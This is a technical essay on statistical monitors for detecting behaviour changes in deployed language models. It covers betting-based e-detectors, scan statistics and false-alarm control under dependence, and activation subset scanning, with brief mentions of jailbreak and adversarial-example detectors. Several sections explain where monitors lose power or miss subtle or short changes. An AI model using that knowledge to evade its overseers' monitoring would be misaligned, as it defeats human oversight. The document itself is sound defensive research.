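All of these monitors require the operator to choose a score in advance. If the operator logs only refusals, the monitor will not detect a change in tone, however much evidence it accumulates. E-detectors are running monitors that can change what they test for during monitoring and still control false alarms.

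An imaginary bettor bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Before seeing each new output, the bettor chooses a function $f_t$, called a witness, that should be higher after a change than before it. The choice may depend on all past outputs. The return $r_t$ is the witness's value on the new output minus its normal average. If the bettor stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of their wealth, the bet multiplies that wealth by $1+\lambda r_t$. When nothing has changed, the average return is zero, so no strategy can make money on average.

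This betting method is closely related to CUSUM, as an example with refusal flags shows. The witness is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and its normal average is 0.02. If $\lambda$ is 1.02, a refusal doubles the bettor's wealth and any other answer multiplies it by 0.98. These are the likelihood ratios for a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 4%, so the logarithm of the wealth rises and falls like the CUSUM total.

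Nobody knows when a change will begin, so the bettor starts a new bet with one unit of money at every step. The total wealth of all these bets is

$$M_t = (1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t)$$

After 10,000 steps the bettor has put in 10,000 units, and if nothing has changed, the expected total wealth is at most that amount. A monitor that raises an alarm when the total reaches 10,000 therefore has an average run length of at least 10,000 steps. The CUSUM version uses the wealth of the single best bet instead of the total, which again searches over every starting point.

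The operator rarely knows the witness's normal average, so Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, estimate it from a calibration set of normal outputs. The bettor must not use this set when choosing the witness. They prove that the average run length reaches its target as the calibration set grows. In their simulations, 30 outputs were enough, but with 10 the monitor fell short of the strictest target, an average run length of 10,000.

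Zhou and colleagues tested several ways to choose the witness:

- The embedding monitor looks for the point in the past data where the average embedding changed most, then trains a classifier to tell the outputs before that point from those after it. The classifier becomes the next witness. This search over starting points is itself a small scan.
- The concept monitor uses GPT-4.1 mini to describe each output in key phrases and groups the phrases into topics. The model then turns the topics whose frequency changed most into yes-or-no questions, and a classifier uses the answers.
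- The ensemble averages the wealth of the embedding and concept monitors.

The experiments compared these adaptive monitors with fixed ones, which also accumulated evidence but always measured the same thing. One fixed monitor measured how far each embedding was from the normal average. Another measured its similarity to a written description of the actual change. The experiments used three datasets and gave every monitor the same false-alarm target.

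In the restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The concept monitor detected this fastest and was only slightly slower than an ideal monitor that knew the exact difference between the average embeddings before and after the change. The ensemble was second fastest. The fixed monitor that had a description of the change was slow, so knowing what will change does not help much if the description translates poorly into an embedding.

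In two separate tests on bird photographs, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of birds with yellow bills from 17% to 64% and the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. The ensemble was fastest in both tests, and the concept monitor was second.

The third dataset came from rheumatology clinics at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI system drafts clinical notes and doctors edit them. The vendor updated the model on February 25, 2026, and disclosed little beyond the date. All the adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed ones. The ensemble and the embedding monitor were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The concept monitor gave more useful explanations. In one stream, for example, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical content fell from 93% to 60%, which matched what the doctors reported.

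These results support adaptive monitoring for large, sudden changes but provide little evidence about subtle drift. The artificial changes were all at least 36 percentage points, and every stream switched abruptly from old data to new. The streams had at most 350 observations, and the false-alarm targets included an average run length of 300, which would produce about 33 false alarms in 10,000 unchanged answers. The comparison included only running monitors, so it does not show how a retrospective scan would have performed.

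The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the observations are independent and always measured the same way. A silent update to GPT-4.1 mini could therefore cause a false alarm in the concept monitor, just as an updated judge can shift ratings.

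## Where false-alarm control fails

A study of childhood leukaemia in Ohio appeared to test each of 1,600 points on a map separately. Kulldorff (2010), in *Multiple Testing*, pointed out that, if so, its method did not adjust for the number of places tested. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would flag about 80 of the points. A scan of a 10,000-step log tests about 50 million windows. Several methods can control its false alarms, but they all assume something about what an unchanged log looks like, and real logs often break that assumption.

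### Thresholds that work when steps are independent

*Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calculates that 100 independent tests at the 5% level have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one false positive. Bonferroni correction reduces that chance to 5% or less, even if the tests are not independent. But the correction is much stricter than necessary when windows overlap. For 50 million windows and a 10% chance of a false alarm, it sets the threshold at 5.9 standard deviations, compared with 4.71 for the plain scan. A shift of a given size would have to last nearly 50% longer to be detected as reliably.

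Tail approximations account for the overlap between windows. In an unchanged log of 10,000 independent, normally distributed scores, an average of more than 1,100 windows of 100 to 5,000 steps will score above four standard deviations, yet only about 15% of such logs will contain any window that high. High scores come in clumps because overlapping windows have similar scores. A tail approximation estimates the number of clumps, which is much smaller than the number of windows.

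Shuffling accounts for the overlap without a formula. Each shuffled copy of the log has the same 50 million opportunities for a high score to arise by chance, with the same overlaps, so the highest scores in the copies already reflect the size of the whole search. Comparing the real log's maximum with these scores is exact if the scores of an unchanged log are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution the same. Every ordering of the scores is then equally likely, so the real log's maximum is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled ones.

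This protection reduces power very little. Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues (2015), in *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies*, proved that on very long logs of independent scores, a scan calibrated by shuffling is as powerful as one that uses the exact distribution of scores under unchanged behaviour. The proof covers normally distributed scores, Poisson counts and yes-or-no flags. They also studied a scan that replaces each score with its rank. Its threshold depends only on the length of the log, so the operator can calculate it once for each length. With normally distributed scores, the rank scan needs a shift only 1.023 times as large as the shuffled scan needs, provided the change is not too short.

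Ranks would be a poor choice for refusal flags, though, because most flags are tied at zero and the method breaks ties at random, which adds noise. A rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 4% shifts the average flag by 0.14 standard deviations but the average rank by only 0.035.

### Steps that depend on each other

In a real log, neighbouring scores often resemble each other. Suppose that scores have a variance of 1 and that successive scores have a correlation of $\rho$, which falls to $\rho^2$ at two steps, $\rho^3$ at three, and so on. The variance of the sum over a long window of $w$ steps is then

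$$\operatorname{Var}(x_1+\dots+x_w) \approx w\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

instead of $w$. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1.86 times as large and the standard deviation 1.36 times as large. A long window that appears to be 4.5 standard deviations above normal is therefore really only 3.3 above. In any given window, chance produces an excess of 3.3 standard deviations some 140 times as often as one of 4.5. A plain scan that kept its threshold at 4.71 would raise a false alarm in nearly every unchanged log.

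Shuffling single steps does not prevent these false alarms. It removes the correlation between neighbouring steps, so the scan statistic's maximum is lower in the shuffled copies than in the original log, even when behaviour has not changed.

Kleinman (2007), in *Clustering under the null*, showed a similar failure on simulated disease counts for 501 zip codes in Massachusetts. When every zip code had the same risk, two scans never gave a p-value below 0.05. He then gave each zip code a 1% chance per day of a harmless burst of about 20 cases instead of five, as might happen when a family falls ill together. Both scans then gave a p-value below 0.05 on all but one of 386 days. Kleinman calls the example exaggerated, but smaller bursts distort a scan in the same way.

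Retries could produce such bursts in a log. Suppose users often rephrase a refused request, so each refusal has a 50% chance of leading straight to another. Refusals then come in runs that average two, which roughly triples the variance of their count. The 60 refusals in the changed stretch of the running example would then be 3.2 standard deviations above normal instead of 5.5.

Repeated prompts are another source of dependence. In *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for asking a language model the same question many times, Żatuchin (2026) warns that tests which treat the answers as independent produce too many false positives. One reason given is that the answers share a prompt, which also affects a scan. If an automated test sends each prompt 20 times in a row, the scores will rise and fall with the prompts. The other reason is that the tokens within an answer depend on each other. This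 matters little for a scan that reduces each answer to one score, because it does not connect one answer with the next.

A common way to handle dependence between steps is block shuffling, which cuts the log into blocks and shuffles them without changing the order inside each one. With a correlation of 0.3, dependence raises the variance to 1.86 times its independent value, and shuffling blocks of 50 steps preserves nearly all of the increase, giving 1.83. But a change shorter than a block survives every shuffle, so the shuffled copies have maxima about as high as the real log's and the scan finds nothing unusual. If dependence lasts for days, the blocks must too, and the scan then misses short changes.

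Kleinman proposes a related fix, which replaces the null hypothesis of equal risk everywhere with one that no cluster is bigger than usual. The shuffled data should then contain a typical number of clusters of typical size. For a log, the operator could shuffle whole user conversations, and a test harness could shuffle whole batches of outputs from the same prompt.

The operator can also model the dependence. In *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data*, Herlands, McFowland and colleagues (2018) fit a Gaussian process, a model that specifies how strongly any two observations vary together. Their likelihood ratio uses these correlations, and they set its threshold by scanning data simulated from the fitted model. To keep a suspected anomaly from distorting its own baseline, they predict the normal values inside each candidate set from the data outside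 it. But they estimate the model's parameters from all the data, because they assume anomalies are rare. A drift that fills most of a log violates that assumption, and a flexible model could fit it as ordinary slow variation.

None of these repairs restores the sensitivity the operator would have with independent scores. With a correlation of 0.3, a sustained shift must last 1.86 times as long to be equally detectable, even if the operator knows the correlation exactly.

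### Changes in users and prompts

A scan can correctly detect a change in the scores and still mislead the operator about the model. Suppose the model in the running example refuses 1% of ordinary requests and 11% of security-related ones. If security questions make up 10% of traffic, the overall refusal rate is 2%. If their share rises to 30% for 1,500 answers, perhaps because a course on hacking has started, the rate rises to 4%. The log then looks like the one in which the model changed. Shuffling the flags would correctly confirm that the refusal rate rose, even though the model stayed the same.

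The operator can correct for this by calculating the expected number of refusals separately for each kind of request. At the normal rates, 1,050 ordinary requests and 450 security questions should lead to 60 refusals, which is the number observed. A shuffling test can make the same correction by moving flags only between answers to the same kind of request. Each shuffled copy then keeps the surge of security questions in place, with about as many refusals there as in the original log.

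This correction works only for differences that the operator has recorded. For example, the security questions might become more dangerous, and the model would refuse more of them without having changed. The correction can also remove part of a real effect. If the model becomes stricter and frustrated users stop asking about security, the change in the model has caused the change in the mix of requests.

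Disease surveillance can adjust for some changes without identifying their causes. *Laboratory-Based Prospective Surveillance for Community Outbreaks of Shigella spp. in Argentina* describes a scan that shuffles cases while keeping the total for each day and each area fixed. A seasonal rise everywhere is present in every shuffled copy, so it causes no alarm. An operator could keep the daily total and each customer's total fixed in the same way. The scan would then find a fault that affected only some customers, but it would miss an update that changed the model for everyone equally, because that change would also be present in every shuffled copy.

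Using a fixed set of prompts removes users from the comparison. Żatuchin's data, which count the brands a model named in each answer, give an idea of how much variation this avoids. For repeated answers to one question, the variance of the count was 0.17 to 0.31 times the mean, depending on the model. Pooling answers to different questions raised the ratio to between 1.40 and 1.54. However, this method misses any change that affects only requests unlike the fixed prompts.

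### Simulated thresholds on real data

Neill measured how much these problems matter in practice, using the Allegheny County health data. He compared each day's highest score with the highest scores in 100 datasets simulated without an outbreak, a procedure called randomisation testing. About 5% of ordinary days should have a p-value below 0.05. The table gives the actual shares, along with the time the forecast-based Poisson scan took to detect medium-sized outbreaks, again with one false alarm allowed a month.

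| Dataset | Ordinary days flagged, Kulldorff | Ordinary days flagged, forecast (Poisson) | Days to detect, with randomisation | Days to detect, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 4.6% | 6.8% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Thermometers | 14% | 16% | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Cough and cold medicine | 54% | 52% | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Fever medicine | 36% | 40% | 5.9 | 4.0 |

The false-positive rates of all twelve methods on the three sales datasets ranged from 11% to 57%. The simulated data varied far less than the real data. Total sales of cough and cold medicine averaged 2,428 units a day. A Poisson distribution with that mean has a standard deviation of 49, but the real standard deviation was 923, partly because of seasons and days of the week. Emergency visits were much closer to a Poisson distribution, and both Poisson methods gave roughly correct p-values for them.

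Lowering the p-value threshold did not solve the problem, because so many ordinary days had the lowest possible p-value that the test could not separate them from outbreaks. Increasing the simulations to 1,000 barely helped with cough and cold medicine, where detection still took 6.2 days. Fitting a Gumbel curve to the simulated maxima removed the ties, but detection was mostly no faster than with the raw scores. Neill had to set the p-value threshold at about 4 in 10 trillion to get one false alarm a month with the Poisson scan on cough and cold medicine.

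He therefore recommends setting the threshold from the highest scores in past data, preferably covering at least a year. For a language model, the past data would have to be plentiful, come from similar traffic and contain no unnoticed behaviour changes. A nightly scan produces 365 such scores a year, but an operator who scans one finished log may have no comparable earlier logs.

Neill's simulations drew new counts from an assumed distribution, so his results do not show that shuffling is useless. Shuffling reuses the real scores and so preserves how widely they vary, but it would still not have accounted for the seasonal and weekly patterns.

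### Scanning a growing log

Scanning the same log every night creates another multiple-testing problem. *Prospective time periodic geographical disease surveillance using a scan statistic* (Kulldorff, 2001) proposed repeating a scan at regular intervals to find disease clusters that are still active. A scan at the 5% level accounts for all the windows it searches that night, but not for the scans on other nights. Over a year of nightly scans, about 18 will raise an alarm even if nothing changes.

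Researchers disagree about how to account for repeated scans. According to *Evaluation of Scan Methods Used in the Monitoring of Public Health Surveillance*, one approach adjusts each p-value for earlier scans. The other converts the unadjusted p-value into a recurrence interval, the time between scans divided by the p-value. A nightly scan with a p-value of 0.01 has a recurrence interval of 100 days.

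Correa, Assunção and Costa (2014) "strongly oppose" prospective scanning under the usual alarm rules, including those in SaTScan, in *A critical look at prospective surveillance using a scan statistic*. They argue that the rules do not properly adjust for repeated tests, so the significance level is unrelated to either the recurrence interval or the average run length. They also found that the average run length is infinite in some cases, which they say makes the method ineffective.

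Making the average run length infinite can slow the detection of real changes. Suppose an operator wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. At least 95% of unchanged logs would then never cause one, so the average time to a false alarm would be infinite. To achieve this, the operator has to divide the 5% among an endless series of scans, for example by allowing a 2.5% chance on the first night and steadily less afterwards, which leaves 0.0005% for the hundredth. The threshold therefore keeps rising, and the monitor takes longer and longer to detect a change.

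The case for the prospective scan rests on the meaning of its recurrence interval. *Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan* (2026) uses a threshold of 100 days and explains that, if there is no real clustering, chance should produce an average of one signal that strong in any 100-day period. The New York City Health Department calls a signal weak if its recurrence interval is between 100 days and a year, and very strong if it is at least ten years. The expected number of chance signals is correct as long as each night's p-value is correct, because expected numbers can be added even when the scans share most of their data.

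An operator cannot read the expected wait for a false alarm from a recurrence interval. *On the use and evaluation of prospective scan methods for health-related surveillance* (Woodall, Marshall and colleagues, 2008) showed that the interval misses important aspects of a monitor's performance. The dissertation *Evaluation of Scan Methods* found that its supposed relationship with the average time to an alarm disappears when successive monitoring statistics are correlated. In a growing log they usually are correlated, because a chance cluster that is significant tonight will probably still be significant tomorrow. If each false alarm lasts five nights on average, a recurrence interval of 100 days means one false episode about every 500 days. The dissertation therefore suggests reporting the average time between episodes and their average length.

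*Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires' disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015* (2019) simulated prospective scanning on real disease reports from ten US states. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the scans produced 39 separate signals, none of which matched a cluster that health departments had identified by traditional means. Only seven had p-values below 0.01. Some of the 39 may have been real clusters that the departments missed, but most were tiny, typically with three to six cases.

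In 2025, *Assessing spatial variability in observed infectious disease spread in a prospective time–space series* still reported substantial disagreement over how to control false positives. It notes that fully adjusting for earlier scans reduces statistical power, and that some investigators use a stricter significance level instead, such as 0.01. It also cites the view that an alarm in ongoing monitoring should be treated as a signal to investigate, not as a formal hypothesis test. That view is reasonable for language model alarms if someone has time to check them. An operator who plans automatic rollbacks needs a stated false-alarm rate, which e-detectors and other monitors designed around average run length can provide.

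### Many scans at once

An operator who tracks 20 scores on five prompt sets for three models has 300 logs to scan. If each scan has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the 300 scans will raise 15 false alarms on average when nothing has changed. Even a single score can need separate scans for high and low values, which together have nearly a 10% chance of a false alarm.

Bonferroni correction is practical here. It lowers the level for each of the 300 scans to 0.017%, which raises the plain scan's threshold on independent normal scores from about 4.9 to 6.0 standard deviations. A shift of a given size would then have to last about 40% longer for the scan to detect it equally often. The added computation is a bigger drawback, because each log needs at least 5,999 shuffles to produce a p-value as low as 0.017%.

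If the 20 scores come from the same answers, shuffling can be less conservative than a Bonferroni correction. The operator shuffles whole answers, which keeps each answer's 20 scores together and preserves the correlations between them, and records the highest result across all the scores after each shuffle. Adding a second, nearly identical toxicity rating then barely raises the alarm threshold, whereas Bonferroni would count it as a full extra test. The scores must first be on a comparable scale, or most of the maxima will come from the most variable one. Scans that also search over groups of neurons have additional calibration problems.

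Tests that nobody counts are harder to correct for. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* gives the example of a researcher who runs two tests on one dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. Most people would expect a correction for two tests, and under Bonferroni the second result would no longer be significant. If two teams each ran one of the tests, both would probably report a finding. The same can happen when several teams at a company scan the same log. Correcting each new analysis for earlier ones requires someone to keep a list of the analyses. The paper shows that this kind of correction can reduce false positives, although every scheme it considers has some drawback.

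### Scores chosen after looking at the log

Scans are good at testing a suspicion about a particular place or period. *Evaluating cluster alarms* (1998) used one to investigate a reported brain cancer cluster in Los Alamos, New Mexico. The scan took into account that people had picked that place and time for the high count, and the excess was not significant.

A scan doesn't control false alarms if the operator picks the score after looking at the data. Suppose an operator reading a log notices that the model used the word "lantern" unusually often one week, then scans the same log using whether each answer contains "lantern" as the score. The shuffled copies account for all the weeks in which "lantern" could have been common, but not for all the other words the operator could have noticed. If there are 10,000 such words and they vary independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one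 will have a p-value below 1 in 10,000 even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

The problem can arise even when a reader tests only one word, if they chose it after reading the log. A commenter on a 2014 blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes a paper's warning that analysts can easily look at a dataset and then construct "completely reasonable rules" that lead to significance. Even comparisons that nobody made can affect the results, though the commenter is not entirely convinced of this. A p-value describes how often a whole procedure would give such a strong result by chance, and in another unchanged log the same reader would have noticed and tested a different word. A valid shuffling test would have to repeat the choice of word on every shuffled copy, which is possible for an automatic search through the vocabulary but not for a person's impression.

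The simplest repair is to choose the score on one set of data and test it on another. If the change is still under way, the test can use new answers. For a temporary change that has ended, the operator can randomly split the conversations into two halves, look for unusual words in one half and scan the other. This halves the data scanned, so the excess in the changed stretch would fall from 5.5 standard deviations to 3.9. E-detectors avoid the problem by using only outputs already tested to choose what to measure.

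### Size and edges of the winning window

Even a true alarm tends to exaggerate the change. Suppose a judge's ratings shift by 0.1 standard deviations for 1,600 steps, which gives a signal strength of 4. The plain scan's threshold is 4.71, so the stretch crosses it only when chance adds to the shift, about 24% of the time. The average estimate in those cases is 0.13, a third too large. The exaggeration shrinks as the signal gets stronger, so it is worst for the subtle changes a scan is meant to find. The search exaggerates the change further by picking the start and end that make the window look most extreme.

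The estimated edges of the changed stretch are uncertain too. When a scan looks for high refusal rates, the highest-scoring window always begins and ends with a refusal, because cutting off an answered request at either end raises the score. By a standard approximation, each estimated edge will be about 200 outputs off on average, and more than 500 off one time in ten. A longer log would not help much, since only the outputs near an edge help locate it. An operator who wants to know which system update caused the change should therefore consider every update within several hundred outputs of the estimated edge.

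Boscoe (2008), in *A valuable advance in the application of the spatial scan statistic*, complained that researchers had generally neglected questions of interpretation like these. He praised a method that runs SaTScan repeatedly with different limits on cluster size and combines the results. In a log, answers that fall inside the best window under every reasonable limit are more likely to belong to the change than answers that do so under only one.

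To estimate the size of the change, the operator needs data that was not used to find the window. This can come from conversations in the same period that were set aside before the scan. If the old version of the model is still available, the operator can also send new prompts to both versions and compare their answers.

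## Scanning activations for affected neurons and inputs

Most of the scans described so far use one score per step, but a model's activations provide thousands. One layer of OPT 6.7B, a language model from Facebook, has 4,096 neurons, and each produces a number for every input. A behaviour change may affect only some of these neurons, and only on some inputs. Averaging over the layer would dilute the change, while testing each neuron separately would miss a shift that is small in each affected neuron. Subset scanning searches for the group of neurons and inputs whose activations together look least normal. Researchers at IBM Research Africa have applied it to networks that process speech, images and text.

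### From activations to p-values

The operator first records activations on $B$ reference inputs known to be normal. The activation $z_{mj}$ of neuron $j$ on a new input $m$ then gets an empirical p-value, which is roughly the share of reference activations at least as high:

$$p_{mj} = \frac{1+\#\{b : z_{bj}\ge z_{mj}\}}{B+1}$$

If 19 of 999 reference activations are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.02. When nothing has changed, each neuron's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of its activation distribution. Methods that use such p-values are called non-parametric scan statistics, and they suit activations because these are often too skewed for a normal distribution to fit well. The formula detects only unusually high activations, but reversing the inequality detects unusually low ones.

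### Two ways to score a group

Suppose a group of neurons and inputs contains $N$ p-values, of which $N_\alpha$ are below some level $\alpha$. Chance alone should put about $\alpha N$ of them there. If there are more, the Berk-Jones score is

$$N\left[\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\ln\frac{N_\alpha/N}{\alpha} + \left(1-\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\right)\ln\frac{1-N_\alpha/N}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

and the higher-criticism score is

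$$\frac{N_\alpha-\alpha N}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

The Berk-Jones statistic is the likelihood ratio for comparing refusal flags with a forecast, with p-values at or below $\alpha$ in place of refusals and $\alpha$ as the forecast rate. Higher criticism measures how many standard deviations the number of these p-values is above its expected value. The scan tries several values of $\alpha$ and keeps the highest score, so it can detect a few extreme activations or many moderately high ones.

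The two scores can disagree about which group is more anomalous, as in this example with $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Group | p-values | Expected below 0.05 | Observed below 0.05 | Berk-Jones | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 answers, 50 neurons | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| 1 answer, 10 neurons | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

If the p-values were independent and the operator had chosen both groups in advance, a count at least as high as the large group's would occur by chance about once in 29,000 tries, and one at least as high as the small group's about once in 1,000. Berk-Jones is therefore right to rank the large group higher. Higher criticism overrates the small group because it measures the excess in standard deviations, which is a poor way to judge how unlikely a count is when the expected count is only 0.5.

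*Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2021) compared the two scores on computer-generated images of handwritten digits. The measure was AUC, the probability that a generated image scores higher than a real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In one layer, Berk-Jones had an AUC of 0.96 on single images and higher criticism had 0.66.

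### Sorting instead of checking every subset

A test set of 800 inputs has $2^{800}$ subsets, and each can be combined with many subsets of neurons. But if the neurons and $\alpha$ are fixed, every group of $k$ inputs has the same number of p-values, so the highest-scoring group of that size is the $k$ inputs with the most p-values below $\alpha$. The scan can therefore sort the inputs by that count and score the top one, the top two and so on, which leaves 800 candidates.

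For example, suppose four answers have 4, 3, 1 and 0 p-values below 0.05 across ten neurons. The Berk-Jones score is 5.6 for the top answer alone, 8.7 for the top two, 7.7 for the top three and 5.6 for all four. The top two form the best group, and the scan doesn't need to score the other 11 combinations. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018) gives more general conditions for this shortcut. The score must rise with the number of small p-values, fall with the total number of p-values, and be convex.

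To search over neurons as well, the scan starts with a random set of neurons, finds the best inputs for them, then holds those inputs fixed and sorts the neurons in the same way. It alternates between inputs and neurons until the score stops rising. At that point, changing only the inputs or only the neurons can't raise the score, but changing both might, so the scan runs again from several random starts. On a desktop computer, Cintas and colleagues' scan of one layer took 62 seconds for a single image and 249 seconds for 1,000.

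### Results on speech and images

*Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) scanned recordings that an attacker had subtly altered to make a speech recogniser transcribe the wrong words. With 800 clean recordings as the reference, scanning the best layer separated altered recordings from other clean ones with an AUC of 0.98. In another layer the AUC was 0.04, so altered recordings almost always looked more normal than clean ones. The scan looked only for high activations, so one possible reason is that the attack lowered them in that layer.

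Scanning many inputs together can reveal a pattern that is too faint to detect in any one of them. Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, looked for images that people had judged creative among the outputs of an image generator. On handwritten digits, scanning the generator's activations for one image at a time gave an AUC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Scanning whole sets of images distinguished sets with 10% creative images from sets with none, with an AUC of 0.97.

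Anomalous inputs are harder to identify when they make up a small share of the set. In the 2021 experiments on generated faces, when half of the set was generated, 94% of the images the scan picked out at one layer were generated. This fell to 48% when a tenth of the set was generated.

### False statements in BERT and OPT

In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models. They tested whether the activations of BERT and OPT 6.7B distinguish true statements about cities, such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya", from false ones. The reference data were 1,500 true statements. Each of ten test sets had 800 statements, 80 of them false.

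One version of the scan searched for high and low activations separately and combined the results. The other searched for both at once and combined its top three groups. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on 1,739 false statements and a similar number of true ones, all about topics other than cities. The table gives precision (the share of flagged statements that were false), followed by recall (the share of false statements that the method flagged).

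| Model and layer | Trained classifier | Scan, high and low separately | Scan, both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 10 | 10% / 73% | 9% / 61% | 11% / 63% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 13% / 43% | 7% / 47% | 9% / 39% |
| OPT, layer 20 | 33% / 74% | 45% / 61% | 16% / 73% |
| OPT, layer 24 | 27% / 75% | 69% / 42% | 15% / 69% |

Flagging statements at random would give a precision of 10%, so none of the methods found much in BERT. In layer 20 of OPT, the separate scan flagged about 107 statements, of which 48 were false, and the classifier flagged about 180, of which 59 were false. Rateike and colleagues describe the scan's performance as comparable to the classifier's, which is impressive for a method that had seen no false statements. But the scan's reference data were about cities, while the classifier had trained only on other topics. The results also varied widely with the layer and the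 version of the scan, and an operator without labelled examples would not know which to choose.

The scan did badly when few inputs were affected. In a test on stereotypes, it had 89% precision and 91% recall in one OPT layer when half of the sentences were stereotyped. When only a tenth were, precision fell to 13% and recall to 40%. A log may be easier to scan in this respect, because a temporary change can affect most of the answers in one window even if those answers are a small share of the whole log.

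Later detectors have done much better on individual inputs. *LLMScan* (2024), which learns from labelled examples, had an average AUC above 0.99 for both jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and toxic content. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) needs only clean examples. It nearly matched LLMScan on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and did slightly worse on smaller models. Both judge each input separately, so if applied to a log they would be per-step monitors.

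The most informative layer also seems to depend on the task. *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cintas and colleagues in which the internal representations of different personas diverged most in later layers. In the work on generated images, early and middle layers were often the best.

### Large groups score high by chance

The search makes scores hard to calibrate because it can find a high-scoring group even in an ordinary input. Suppose a scan covers one such input and $J$ neurons. For a given $\alpha$, about $\alpha J$ neurons have p-values below it by chance, and the scan can pick exactly those. Since every p-value in that group is below $\alpha$, the Berk-Jones score is $\alpha J\ln(1/\alpha)$. This is highest at $\alpha = 1/e$, or about 0.37, where it equals $J/e$. A layer of 4,096 neurons would therefore score about 1,500 on an ordinary input.

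*Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (Wang, Neill and Chen, 2022) studied the same problem in networks, where the scan may choose only connected groups of points. Even with no anomaly present, the expected score of the best group ranged from 132 to 2,677, depending on the network. The scan also tends to return groups that are far too large, because it adds points that have small p-values by chance.

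The underlying error is using $\alpha$ as the expected share of small p-values in a group that the scan selected for having many. Wang and colleagues replace $\alpha$ in the Berk-Jones formula with $\alpha'(N,\alpha)$, the share expected in the best group of size $N$ when nothing is wrong. They estimate it by running the search on 200 copies of the network with random p-values.

The correction is easy to calculate for neurons with no connections between them. About 205 of 4,096 neurons have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so the best group of 1,000 should contain all 205, or 20.5%. This group scores 147 against an expected share of 5%, but zero against the corrected share of 20.5%.

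In tests with artificial anomalies on real networks, the calibrated scan had an average F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for the best competing method. Without calibration, the same search did worse than all but one of the competing methods, so the improvement came from the calibration.

### Adding a time window

None of these activation-scanning studies uses the order of the inputs. If an operator scanned the refusal flags of the running example this way, the best group would be all 230 refusals, wherever they occurred. To find a period of changed behaviour, the scan has to consider only runs of consecutive answers.

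This makes part of the search easier, because the log has 50 million windows, compared with $2^{10{,}000}$ subsets of answers, and a single sort finds the best neurons for each window and each $\alpha$. With ten values of $\alpha$ and 4,096 neurons, the scan needs about 2 trillion counts for all windows, or about 4 billion for the reduced set of 103,000 windows described earlier. But unlike a scan of one score, this scan also selects from $2^{4{,}096}$ possible groups of neurons in each window, so the threshold has to account for that choice as well as for the length of the window.

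The potential gain is large. Suppose 50 of the 4,096 neurons shift upward by 0.1 standard deviations for 1,500 answers. In the right window, the average of each affected neuron is 3.9 standard errors above normal. The plain scan would miss this, because its threshold is about 4.9 even when it covers only one neuron. But if the operator computes one p-value per neuron for the whole window, about 39 of the 50 should fall below 0.001, compared with about four of the other neurons by chance.

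That calculation assumes independent neurons, but real ones are correlated. On an ordinary input, an average of 205 p-values in this layer fall below 0.05, with a standard deviation of 14 if the neurons are independent. If their activations are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation is about 143. Hundreds of neurons will then often look unusual together even when the input is ordinary.

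Simulating p-values independently, as Wang and colleagues do, would therefore set the threshold too low. It is safer to set the threshold from past logs, as Neill did with the health data, using stretches left out of the reference data. If the score itself modelled the correlations, the sorting shortcut would no longer work, because a neuron's contribution would depend on which others were in the group. Herlands and colleagues, whose score does model correlations, restrict their search to points near one another.

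Wang and colleagues' study of COVID-19 used a scan to follow groups that change over time. They made a separate point for each of 3,234 US counties in each of 25 weeks, and linked each point to the same county and its neighbours in the following week. A connected group could then spread or shrink from week to week, and the top group lasted 16 weeks. A similar scan could track a behaviour change that gradually involves more neurons, although there is no map showing which neurons are neighbours.

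A change in what users ask about can look like a change in the model's behaviour in this scan, as it can in a scan of embeddings. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that the neurons associated with a persona vary significantly by topic in a Llama and a Qwen model. Rateike and colleagues avoided the problem by using statements about cities for both the reference and the test. To scan a deployment log, an operator would need reference answers for every common type of request.

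### Activation shifts after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) can shift activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web texts. The average difference in activations often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent with access to this information was more than 30 times as successful at identifying specific details of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace.

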